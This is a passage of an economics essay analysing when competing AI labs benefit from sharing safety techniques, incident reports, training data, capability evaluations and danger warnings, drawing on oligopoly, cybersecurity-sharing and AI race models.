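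Some AI safety techniques probably fit this example. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety work can also improve a model's performance, and cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In the quantity-setting example, a technique that makes customers willing to pay 3 more has the same effect on profits as one that cuts costs by 3. A lab that gave such a technique to a rival would therefore lose sales to it. The paper is about rival states, so applying its point to companies is an inference.

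Other safeguards raise costs, so a rival that learns about them may choose not to use them. If only one of the two firms uses a safeguard that adds 1 to its unit cost, that firm earns 11.1 and its rival earns 18.8. If the rival adopts the safeguard too, each earns 13.4. The first firm therefore has good reason to explain how the safeguard works, but the rival will use it only if it expects to save more than 5.3 from having fewer accidents. This suggests that a lab has little commercial reason to withhold a safeguard that slows its models down, and that its rivals have little commercial reason to adopt it.

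States have shared safety know-how with their rivals. Bucknall and colleagues report that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides benefited from a lower risk of accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

An agreement can also restrict what recipients do with a technique. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as detecting threats, testing models for dangerous behaviour and repairing known safety gaps. If a rival could use the innovator's technique only to prevent accidents and not to cut its costs, the innovator would keep its profit of 36. The restriction can't protect that profit when the same training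 improves both safety and the product, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Who pays for the research

The discussion so far assumes that the technique already exists. Firms also have to decide how much to spend on finding the next one, and they will spend less if rivals get the results for free. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. When one firm's research lowers its own cost, its rival's cost falls by a fraction of that amount.

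The table applies this model to the two firms above, before either has made a discovery. A firm has to spend x² for its own research to cut its cost by x. The firms either choose their research separately or choose it together to maximise joint profit. Either way, they compete on output afterwards.

| Share that spills over | How they choose research | Cost cut from own research | Total output | Profit per firm |
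|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Separately | 3.4 | 10.3 | 14.7 |
| None | Together | 1.5 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Half | Either way | 2.7 | 10.7 | 21.3 |
| All | Separately | 1.7 | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| All | Together | 4.8 | 14.4 | 28.8 |

If all the results spill over and the firms plan their research separately, each does half as much as it would if it could keep its results, because each discovery helps its rival as much as itself. If they plan together, each counts the benefit to the other and does nearly three times as much research. When nothing spills over, one firm's research only takes sales from the other, so firms that plan together agree to do less, and buyers get less output. In a 1990 correction to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin wrote that cooperation in research raises both research and output only if the spillovers are large enough. In this example, they must exceed one half.

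Free-riding does less damage here than one might expect. With full spillovers and separate decisions, each firm cuts its own cost by 1.7 and gains another 1.7 from its rival's research. Its cost falls by 3.4 in total, the same as without spillovers, but it spends only a quarter as much on research. The firms lose more by missing out on the extra research they would have done if they had planned it together. If safety research works in a similar way, labs that promise to share their techniques would gain from also agreeing on how much research each will fund.

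### Incident reports as signals of a common hazard

An incident report may contain no safety technique. A lab might report that users had talked its model into helping with a cyberattack, even if the lab did not know how to prevent this. Other labs would still learn something about a hazard that their own models probably share, which makes the report a noisy signal of a common value.

Whether labs share their reports depends on how they compete and how the hazard affects their business. A hazard may raise the cost of serving each customer, because labs have to pay for monitoring, staff and legal claims, or it may reduce demand, because customers stay away. For labs that set quantities, the two effects are equivalent, and each lab conceals its reports, as the growers concealed their demand forecasts. Labs that set prices share their reports if the hazard reduces demand, as the pizzerias shared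 their forecasts, but conceal them if it raises costs. The table shows this last case for signals with a reliability of 0.5.

| Profit from information | Both conceal | Lab publishes alone | Lab conceals alone | Both publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs set prices, hazard raises costs (b = 0.5) | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.097 | 0.074 |

These labs face a prisoner's dilemma. Pooling their information would more than triple what each lab earns from it. Without pooling, a lab that underestimates the hazard charges too little and attracts customers when they are expensive to serve. But each lab still does better by concealing its own signal, for the same reason as the sellers of substitutes with a common cost in Cason's experiment. If a lab revealed that the cost was high, its rival would raise its price, and customers would move to the lab when they are most expensive to serve. Reciprocal sharing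 would solve the problem, since a lab that withheld its reports would then earn 0.020 instead of 0.074.

These results assume that an incident report is like a forecast, which can be too high or too low. Many reports are closer to the alarms that Çelik and colleagues studied, because a lab either notices a new kind of attack or misses it. Even firms that sell identical products and compete on quantity can gain by pooling alarms, so whether two labs gain from pooling incident data may depend on how often each would find the problem alone.

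### Do AI labs set prices or quantities?

AI labs resemble the pizzerias in some ways. They post a price for a monthly subscription or for each million words their models process, and customers decide how much to use. But labs also resemble the growers, because they have to order chips and data centres long before they know how much capacity they will need. When firms commit to capacity first and set prices later, the outcome can be the same as if they had set quantities. Price-setting therefore probably describes a lab better over a few weeks if it has spare computers, but quantity-setting may be better over several years or when the lab is turning customers away.

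Neither model includes the race to release a better product, which may matter more to a lab than current prices. The models alone are therefore a poor basis for predicting whether labs will hide incident data.

The predicted gains and losses can also be small, as they were for the growers. A lab will probably worry more about how a particular report would affect its reputation or its position in court. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear competitive disadvantage, legal liability or regulatory penalties. It also warns that labs will share less if telling each other about a problem obliges them to report it to a regulator.

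### Harm to people outside the market

Total surplus counts the labs and their customers but leaves out, for example, the victims of a cyberattack that a model helped to carry out. To include them, suppose that the harm they suffer equals the hazard multiplied by total output. The expected harm is then

average hazard × average output + the covariance of hazard and output

In the linear quantity-setting model, pooling does not change average output, but it helps the labs cut output when the hazard is high and expand it when the hazard is low. The covariance between output and the hazard therefore becomes more negative. With identical products and t = 0.5, it goes from −0.40 to −0.44 times the variance of the hazard, and expected harm falls.

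Suppose average output is 80 units and each unit causes outsiders $30 of harm on average, varying by about $20 either way. The hazard adds the same amount to the labs' own unit costs. Expected harm is then $2,240 if the labs conceal their incident data and $2,222 if they pool it. Pooling reduces harm by $18, which is less than 1% but more than the $6.50 that the labs and their customers together gain. If outsiders suffered ten times as much per unit, the reduction would be about $180. Each lab loses $2.40 by pooling, so it has no reason to prevent this harm unless someone pays or compels it to.

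This result depends on strong assumptions. A greater hazard has to raise the labs' own costs or reduce their sales, since otherwise they have no reason to cut output. Harm has to rise in proportion to output, which may not be true of a catastrophe that a single user could cause. The calculation also leaves out making the product safer, which is the main reason for studying incidents.

If labs set prices, the sign can change:

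| How labs compete and what the hazard does | Covariance if concealed | Covariance if shared | Expected harm if they share | What each lab prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities; raises costs or reduces demand | −0.40 | −0.44 | Falls | Conceal |
| Prices; raises costs | −0.29 | −0.44 | Falls | Conceal, unless sharing is reciprocal |
| Prices; reduces demand | −1.71 | −1.56 | Rises | Share |

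In the last row, customers stay away when the hazard is high. When labs understand why their sales have fallen, they cut prices, which brings some customers back when the product is most dangerous. Better information makes these price cuts more accurate. So in the only case where labs would publish their incident data without a rule or reward, publication increases the harm to outsiders. This comparison uses linear demand with b = 0.5 and t = 0.5, and again assumes that labs respond only by changing prices.

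Sharing know-how affects outsiders differently because it changes average output. When the innovator gave away its technique, output rose from 9 to 10. If the technique did nothing for safety, total harm would rise by a ninth. If it also reduced the harm from each unit, sharing would make only the rival's 3 units safer, because the innovator's 6 already had the benefit. Sharing then lowers total harm only if the technique removes more than a quarter of the harm per unit. Similarly, a safety technique that also makes AI much cheaper or more useful could increase total harm when it spreads, even though each use became safer.

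### Free-riding on a rival's security spending

Research on computer security better shows how firms behave when shared findings prevent accidents. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) argues that sharing security methods differs from sharing demand or cost data because someone has to pay to develop the methods. In the paper's model, two firms each spend money to make a breach less likely. When a firm shares, part of its spending also protects the other firm.

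In one of their examples, the chance of a breach is

1 / ((x + 1)(y + 1))

where x is the firm's own spending and y is the part of its rival's spending that it benefits from. The table assumes that a breach costs each firm $100,000, measures x and y in thousands of dollars, and supposes that a firm that shares passes on three quarters of what it develops.

| Who shares | Firm spends | Chance of a breach | Firm's total expected cost |
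|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $9,000 | 10% | $19,000 |
| Both | $4,000 | 5% | $9,000 |
| Only the rival | $2,600 | 3.6% | $6,200 |
| Only the firm | $9,000 | 10% | $19,000 |

When both firms share, each spends less than half as much and is twice as safe. But if one firm stops sharing, its rival has to increase its spending from $4,000 to $9,000. Most of that increase benefits the firm that stopped sharing, whose expected cost falls from $9,000 to $6,200. Gordon and colleagues prove that if firms can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is for neither to share anything. This happens even though their model leaves out competition for customers. If one firm gained sales when the other had a breach, it would have another reason not to share.

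They also prove that enforced sharing always lowers the firms' total costs, but not always the chance of a breach. In another example, the firm responds to its rival's help by cutting its own security spending so far that the chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm accepts this because it saves more on security than it loses from breaches. Outsiders get none of that saving. When their losses are included, total costs in this example rise only if a breach costs outsiders more than ten times what it costs the firm. That would be unusual for a stolen customer list, but a serious AI accident could easily harm the public far more than the lab.

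To stop free-riding, Gordon and colleagues suggest that the sharing organisation charge each member for the losses that other members suffer. It would also return a fixed sum to each member, set so that members pay nothing on average if everyone behaves as intended. Each firm would then share information and spend on security as if it bore the whole group's costs. The organisation would need to verify every loss and know how well each firm's security works. An AI standards body that tried this would also find it hard to put a price on harm to the public.

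Attackers can also respond to what firms do. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes how an organisation that strengthens its defences sends attackers towards others, so each may spend too much on trying not to be the easiest target. They may also invest too little in combining their warnings, because no organisation can produce a combined picture alone. The paper argues this second point by analogy rather than deriving it from its formal model. If these arguments apply to AI, a lab that fixes a jailbreak without telling anyone may move the attackers to a rival's model.

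Sharing about cyber threats has fallen short of its supporters' hopes. *Share and benefit* (Reittinger, Grill and Pernul, 2026) notes that organisations could save money by exchanging threat intelligence but that few do. Michael Daniel heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange such data. In *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* (2025), he writes that the industry has discussed the idea for decades and still struggles to share good data on a large scale, especially under competitive pressure.

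### When security attracts customers

Firms do not always free-ride. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) studies two price-setting firms whose customers care about security. Sharing makes customers more confident in the firm that receives the information, but if news of a breach leaks, the firm that reported the breach loses customers.

The fear of leaks was realistic. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services broke off relations with CERT, a reporting centre sponsored by the US government, after claiming that CERT had passed the company's findings to third parties who might be competitors.

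The pizzeria formulas show why a firm might share anyway. Suppose b = 0.5 and each firm normally earns a margin of $10 per customer. If one firm's security findings bring its rival 300 more customers at the current prices, the rival raises its price by $1.60. The first firm can then charge $0.40 more, and its profit rises by about 8%. But if the findings cut the rival's cost by $3 per customer, the rival lowers its price by $1.60. The first firm then has to charge $0.40 less, and its profit falls by about 8%.

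Gal-Or and Ghose reach the same conclusion in a more general model. Firms share information if doing so increases demand for their rivals' products, and they share less if it lowers their rivals' cost of serving each customer. When one firm spends more on security or shares more, the other does best to do more of both rather than free-ride, because better security at one firm softens price competition.

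Firms with similar products share the most in this model, because each gains more when the other raises its price. In the pizzeria example, a firm whose findings bring its rival 300 customers can lose up to 75 of its own through leaks without ending up worse off when b = 0.5, and up to 135 when b = 0.9. It still shares less than would be best for society, or even for the two firms together, because it ignores the rival's gain. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore recommend that governments encourage firms to coordinate their security, provided they do not also coordinate their prices.

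August, Noh and colleagues (2025), in *Cyberattacks, Operational Disruption, and Investment in Resilience Measures*, come to a different conclusion about competition. In their model, firms share voluntarily only if the market is not very competitive and an attack would be highly disruptive. Making sharing reciprocal can get more firms to take part, but not when competition is intense, because sharing then lowers the industry's profits. Compulsory disclosure can help if protection is expensive, but otherwise it sharply reduces welfare.

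Whether competition between AI labs encourages or discourages sharing may therefore depend on how customers react to a safety failure. If one lab's failure makes people distrust all chatbots, labs have a reason to help each other, as in Gal-Or and Ghose's model. If customers simply move to a safer lab, each lab has a reason to keep its methods to itself. August and colleagues' work also suggests caution about laws requiring labs to disclose everything to their rivals. Requiring labs to report incidents only to a government agency would avoid most of the competitive effects, but other labs would learn nothing unless the agency passed the warnings on.

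### Sharing training data

Labs can also exchange collections of examples, such as thousands of jailbreak attempts for training a filter. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, model firms whose costs fall, or whose products improve, as they train on more data. They point out that in older models, firms instead share information to reduce uncertainty.

When two firms exchange all their data, the firm with less always gains, but the firm with more gains only if its rival contributes enough data. The table shows the smallest share of the combined data that the rival must hold for the larger holder to gain, for a task where the avoidable part of a firm's cost halves each time its data doubles.

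| How similar the products are | Firms set quantities | Firms set prices |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.5 | 33% | 35% |
| d = 0.9 | 40% | 47% |

The larger firm demands more when the products are similar, because its rival's improvement then takes away more of its sales. It demands less when the task is hard to learn and data remains valuable even to a firm that already has a lot. If doubling the data cuts the avoidable cost by only 29%, the first figure in the table falls from 33% to 31%. Tsoy and Konstantinov also prove that an exchange between firms that compete by setting quantities raises total surplus if their costs were close to begin with.

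If firms can share part of their data, even very unequal partners can reach a deal. Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that quantity-setting firms bargain over how much data each will share, and find that the firm with less data shares all of it. For d = 0.5, their formula implies that a firm with twice its rival's data shares about 27% of its own in return, and a firm with four times as much shares about 3%. *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market* (2024) finds that price-setting firms that agree to train a model jointly each contribute all their data, even though the firm with less data free-rides on the other.

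By inference, a lab with a large collection of jailbreaks would exchange it freely with a lab of similar size but give a start-up very little, even though attackers could use the same jailbreaks against the start-up's model. The inference is weaker for data that only prevents accidents, because a rival whose model becomes safer but no cheaper or more attractive to customers takes no sales from the lab that helped it.

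## Sharing capability evaluations and warnings of dangerous capabilities

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, so a lab that shares the results mostly reveals to rivals how far ahead it is. In the oligopoly models' terms, this information is closer to a private value, like a grower's cost, than to a common one, like knowledge of a jailbreak that may work on rivals' models too. The results also have a common part, because a danger in one lab's model will probably appear in others later, and sharing that part works like sharing incident data.

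*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) discusses models that developers use only in-house. Details about these models' capabilities help outsiders judge how risky the models are and how fast a developer is progressing. But the same details can show competitors how the developer divides its computing power, or that it has begun training a new model long before release.

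The growers gained by revealing their costs, but that result does not carry over to a race. A grower who heard that its rival had low costs always planted less, and each dollar of difference in the rival's costs changed its planting by the same amount. A lab that hears its rival is ahead may give up if the gap is large, or skimp on safety to catch up if it is small. Labs also choose between speed and caution, not just a price or a quantity, and an accident at one lab can harm all of them.

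### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of such a race. Each lab has a random capability between 0 and w and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the lab with the highest score builds the first very powerful AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise, it causes a disaster.

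A working AI is worth 1 to the lab that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, a lab gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a lab considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two labs race with w = 2 and e = 1. How much safety they choose depends on what they know:

- If neither lab knows even its own capability, both choose full safety.
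- If each knows only its own capability, each chooses a safety level of half its capability. Weak labs take more risk because they have little chance of winning otherwise.
- If both know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1.

To see why the lead matters, suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. The other lab can overtake it by choosing a safety level just over 0.3 below the leader's. With e = 1, losing is worth nothing, so the other lab gains by overtaking as long as that lower level is above zero. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.3.

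If the labs' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2, the risk of disaster is therefore 25% when each knows only its own capability and 70% when they know both. But if their capabilities are 1.8 and 0.4, knowing both lowers the risk from 10% to zero, because the weaker lab cannot catch up.

The table averages over all possible capabilities, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two labs.

| Range of capability (w) | Enmity (e) | Risk if labs know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if both know both |
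|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

In Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, the danger is always lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. Labs that test their own models already know their own, so their choice is between the last two columns. The last row shows that sharing can lower the risk when enmity is low and differences in capability are small. The formulas therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's summary, which says that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own.

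Lower enmity also makes shared knowledge less dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to labs that promise to give part of any enormous profits to good causes, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. If the two labs with w = 2 and e = 1 each pledged half their winnings to causes they valued at 60 cents for every dollar given, the risk when both know both capabilities would fall from 0.42 to 0.28. Bova and colleagues also find that labs would rarely want to withdraw such a pledge if they learned each other's capabilities after making it.

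### Races that depend partly on luck

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the lab with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They study states competing for a dangerous military technology, so applying their results to companies is an inference. A state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × its lead in performance))

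where m measures how decisive the race is. Suppose two equally capable states both choose full safety, and one then gives up a tenth of it to improve its performance. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% if m = 1, to 65% if m = 6 and to 73% if m = 10. Cutting corners therefore gains little in a race that depends mostly on luck.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that states are always at least as safe when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, even their own, as when each knows only its own. Whether revealing everyone's capabilities is safer still depends on m. In a simulation with high enmity, public knowledge was safer when m was below 6 and more dangerous when m was just above 6, though that threshold depends on the numbers they chose for the simulation.

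This is because public knowledge leads states to compete less when they find they are far apart, but to cut corners when they find they are close. When the race is less decisive, cutting corners achieves less even in a close contest, so the reduction in competition matters more. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that openness is therefore more useful in new fields, where nobody knows which research will succeed, than in the final stage of a race.

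Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without proving it had them. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Proof of the real numbers might have prevented the build-up. By contrast, the Soviet Union launched its Sputnik satellite publicly in 1957, when the two countries were closely matched, and the United States hurried to launch its own within four months. They chose one case for each combination of a small or large gap with public or private knowledge, so the cases illustrate the model but do not test it.

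The model also assumes at first that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's system can cause one too, each state benefits less from its own caution, and the risk is higher regardless of what the states know. This version may fit AI better, because labs that fall behind still release models.

### Knowing whether a rival has slowed down

In these models, each lab decides only once how much risk to take. If labs can respond to each other over time, they can also use knowledge of a rival's position to check whether the rival is holding back.

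*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change the speed of their research at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen whenever the more capable firm's capabilities are ahead of it. The firms may be able to keep their capabilities level with safety if each expects that, should it race, the other will race as soon as it finds out. But rivals see a new model only when its developer deploys it, so a firm can build a lead in secret until then. This delay is like the months it took the flour mills to discover a secret discount.

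The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's condition to a made-up example. Racing raises a firm's profits at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 20%. Firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm.

| Annual rate of disaster when capability is ahead of safety | Longest delay at which the firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | They cannot, however short the delay |
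| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | 3 years |
| 20% or more | Any delay |

The three ranges follow from a theorem, but the percentages and delays depend on the example. How quickly a firm notices that its rival is racing matters only in the middle range. When disaster is unlikely, each firm gains by racing even if its rival notices immediately, and when disaster is very likely, the firms can hold back without watching each other. Even where pacing is possible, both firms may race, because each does best to race if it expects the other to.

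Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR working inside each firm. In their related model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop only if their rivals stop. When they cannot observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will stop first.

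### A warning that hints at progress

Labs may also want to warn the public about one dangerous capability without revealing everything their models can do. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious weaknesses in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and began helping defenders repair the software. Rivals learned from the same announcement that Anthropic had built a model that could find such weaknesses.

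Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a warning that reaches both defenders and a rival. To isolate what the rival can infer, Ding assumes that the warning proves the danger but says nothing directly about the lab's progress. The model has four steps:

1. A lab tests its model and privately learns whether it has a dangerous capability. The lab also knows whether it has made an advance that a rival could still match.
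2. If it has found a danger, it can publish a verified warning or stay silent. Publishing has a cost, such as paying for outside checks, which varies from case to case.
3. Defenders respond to a warning by taking precautions, such as repairing software.
4. The rival decides whether to speed up its research, which is called pursuit.

A verified warning of a dangerous capability gives a rival lab a reason for caution, because speeding up is now riskier. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced projects, so the warning also suggests that the lab sharing it is ahead and that catching up would be more valuable.

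Suppose that a share q = 0.6 of dangerous findings come from advanced labs, and that a rival benefits from pursuit only if it thinks the probability that the lab is advanced is at least u = 0.5. Pursuit lowers an advanced lab's payoff by 2 and a less advanced lab's by 1. Publishing itself lowers a lab's payoff by an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to C, where C = 10.

A lab warns if its reward exceeds the cost of publishing plus its expected loss from pursuit. The reward includes everything the lab gains from warning, such as a lower risk of accidents and any subsidy. So the shares of labs that warn after finding a danger are

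- (reward − 2 × the rate of pursuit) / 10 for advanced labs
- (reward − the rate of pursuit) / 10 for less advanced labs.

Suppose the reward is 2. If the rival never pursued, 20% of advanced labs and 20% of the others would warn. Then 60% of warnings would come from advanced labs, so the rival would gain by pursuing. If the rival always pursued, no advanced lab would warn, so the rival would not benefit from pursuing. The rival therefore pursues after half of all warnings. At that rate, 10% of advanced labs and 15% of the others warn. Since 0.6 × 10% equals 0.4 × 15%, half of the warnings come from advanced labs, and the rival gains nothing by pursuing more or less often.

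If the reward rises to 3, more labs of both kinds warn, and the rival pursues after 75% of warnings instead of 50%. The rival still believes that a lab that warns has a 50% chance of being advanced. Out of every 1,000 dangerous findings, labs publish 180 instead of 120, and the rival pursues after 135 instead of 60.

More generally, if pursuit costs an advanced lab K_H and a less advanced lab K_L, the rate of pursuit is the reward divided by

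K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u)

up to a maximum of 1. In the example, this divisor is 4. Ding proves that the formula gives the only equilibrium in which labs issue warnings and q is greater than u. If q is no greater than u, the rival never pursues.

Because the rival's belief does not change, an authority that examined only the published warnings would not notice that a higher reward had intensified the race. The belief stays exactly constant only if all rivals need the same degree of confidence before they speed up; otherwise it rises slightly with the reward.

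A lab's silence does not reveal that it is hiding a finding, because it may have found nothing or may have a lot to lose by publishing. The result also differs from Raith's, in which telling rivals about one's own position always helped. Here, a rival that learns the other lab is doing well does more rather than less, which hurts the lab that warned.

There is little evidence that real labs behave this way. OpenAI expanded its programme that gives cybersecurity defenders access to its models soon after Anthropic's announcement, but Ding says that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI did report that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, but it was responding to news of progress rather than a safety warning.

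### When warnings reduce accidents

A warning lowers the risk of an accident by alerting defenders, but raises it if a rival speeds up in response. Suppose defenders' precautions lower the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, a rival's pursuit raises it by 4, and the lab would lose 25 in an accident. The lab's reward without a subsidy is then 3% of 25, or 0.75. The table applies Ding's formulas, with the other numbers as before.

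| Subsidy | Total reward | Advanced labs that warn | Other labs that warn | Rate of pursuit after a warning | Average change in accident risk per dangerous finding (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 4% | 6% | 0.19 | −0.10 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 8% | 11% | 0.38 | −0.14 |
| 1.25 | 2 | 10% | 15% | 0.50 | −0.12 |
| 2.25 | 3 | 15% | 23% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3.25 | 4 | 20% | 30% | 1.00 | +0.24 |

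A small subsidy reduces accidents because labs share warnings they would otherwise withhold, but a large one increases accidents because the extra pursuit causes more harm than the extra warnings prevent.

Ding proves that voluntary warnings always lower the risk if avoiding the shared accident is the lab's only reason to publish. A warning can lead others to pursue the dangerous capability, so such a lab would pay to publish only if it expected the warning to make an accident less likely overall. This guarantee can fail if the lab doesn't share the danger its warning creates, for example when the warning protects the lab's own users but the pursuit endangers people whose losses the lab doesn't bear. Subsidies and good publicity can also weaken the guarantee because they give the lab other reasons to publish.

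### Warning defenders without telling rivals

A lab could instead report a danger confidentially to defenders. If rivals never find out, they have no reason to speed up, but a confidential report may reach fewer defenders.

Suppose labs can choose either channel and receive a subsidy of 2.25 for using it. A confidential report lowers accident risk by 2 points, and a public warning lowers it by 3. Including the subsidy, the reward is 2.75 for a confidential report and 3 for a public warning. An advanced lab that chooses confidentiality gives up 0.25 but avoids losing 2 if the rival pursues. It is indifferent between the channels when the rate of pursuit is 0.125.

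In Ding's equilibrium, the rate of pursuit after a public warning falls from 0.75 to that level. Some advanced labs report confidentially, while the less advanced labs that report do so publicly. About 28% of advanced labs and 29% of the others now report their dangerous findings either way. In the example, accident risk falls by 0.68 points per dangerous finding, whereas public warnings alone don't change it.

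The rival's belief after a public warning is still 0.5. If enough advanced labs left the public channel to push the belief below 0.5, the rival would stop pursuing, and advanced labs would have no reason to avoid the channel.

The same model gives a reason for caution about laws that would make labs publish every dangerous finding. Under such a law, the rival would know that 60% of warnings came from advanced labs, so it would always pursue the capability. With the numbers above, each dangerous finding would raise the risk of an accident by 1 point. If the law instead required labs to report these findings confidentially to defenders, each report would lower the risk by 2 points.

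The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of information about capabilities of concern would not count as confidential in Ding's sense, because the members who receive it are rivals. A report sent only to a government agency, or to the maintainers of the vulnerable software, would be closer.

### Publishing every capability finding

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that publishing every discovery eases the race, even if a mere hint of progress can speed up a rival. In the model, each of three labs chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that reaches the most advanced AI earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the business of all three.

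Suppose that if all three labs delayed by one month, the industry's cumulative hazard, a measure of risk that adds up over time, would fall by V. Gan's baseline numbers imply different conditions for accepting the delay:

- Under a common rule that slows every lab equally, the labs lose only 0.25% of the value of their future business by waiting. They accept the delay if V is at least 0.25%.
- A lab that delays alone lowers the hazard by only a third of V. It loses 0.25% by waiting and another 2.5% because its chance of the prize falls. It accepts the delay only if V is at least about 8.3%.
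- If every lab publishes its findings at once, all of them work from the same knowledge and arrive together. A lab that does less research delays everyone, so it cannot fall behind. Its decision changes the hazard and the arrival date by a third as much as a decision by all three would. It therefore accepts a delay if V is at least 0.25%, the same as under the common rule.

Gan proves this last result for any number of labs. Complete and immediate publication removes the contest for the prize and makes each lab weigh the hazard it adds as the whole industry would. If the labs kept separate findings but competition for the prize disappeared, each would still count only a third of the benefit of delay, and V would have to be at least 0.75%.

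The size of the effect depends on numbers that Gan chose or fitted to describe a possible future. In that future, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates the programming work of AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, while coordinating labs take 69 months. Coordination lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, but capability research almost stops, with its share of computing power falling from 50% to 0.06%.

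These figures assume a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead, the same method gives about 4% at the coordinated pace. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of any lab's abilities or of the actual risk.

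In practice, publication would not fully meet the theorem's assumptions. A lab that published its findings late would keep a head start. In Gan's calibration, a three-month lead over two equal rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 39%, and a one-year lead raises it to 55%. Labs could also keep some research secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever the labs published, which Gan does not consider.

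Gan shows how fast labs would work if they all published, but doesn't show that they would choose to. A lab that kept a discovery secret would gain an advantage over the others, much as the innovator in the earlier example earned more by keeping its technique to itself. Someone would therefore have to enforce publication and detect unpublished research.

### Why the conclusions differ

The two papers consider different kinds of disclosure.

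| | Ding | Gan |
|---|---|---|
| What rivals receive | Proof of one danger, from which they infer progress | Every capability finding from every lab, at once |
| Leads | The lab may have a lead that its rival can still overcome | No lab can get ahead |
| Who bears the hazard | A rival that speeds up counts only its own loss from an accident | Each lab weighs the hazard it adds as the industry would |
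| What the paper proves | Warnings cause pursuit if q is greater than u | Complete publication leads to the coordinated pace |
| What depends on chosen numbers | The rate of pursuit and the best subsidy | The 18 and 69 months and the probabilities of catastrophe |

In Ding's model, a rival pursues the lab only if it can catch up. If the lab's lead were too large, news of that lead would discourage the rival. Advanced labs would then have more reason than others to warn of dangerous capabilities, and a warning could slow the race. Under complete publication, as in Gan, the rival already has everything the lab has discovered, so there is no lead to overcome.

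The rival also pursues only because it ignores the harm to the other lab. In the example, pursuit adds 4 percentage points to the chance of an accident in which the lab would lose 25, so the lab's expected loss is 1. Suppose catching up is worth 8 more to the rival when the lab is advanced than when it is not. If the rival also counted the lab's loss, it would need to be 62.5% sure that the lab was advanced before it pursued, instead of 50%. Only 60% of dangerous findings come from advanced labs, so it would never pursue.

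Exchanging evaluation scores would tell rivals more about a lab's position than Ding's warning would, but it wouldn't give rivals the methods that remove leads in Gan's model. It most closely resembles the case in Armstrong and colleagues' and Emery-Xu and colleagues' models where everyone knows everyone's capabilities. Such an exchange would be most dangerous between labs that are close together in the last stage of a decisive race.

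Labs may not need to see their rivals' evaluation scores to check whether those rivals are holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm only has to know whether its rival has kept to the agreed pace. This suggests that an evaluator inside each lab could report whether the lab's models were below an agreed limit without revealing how far below.
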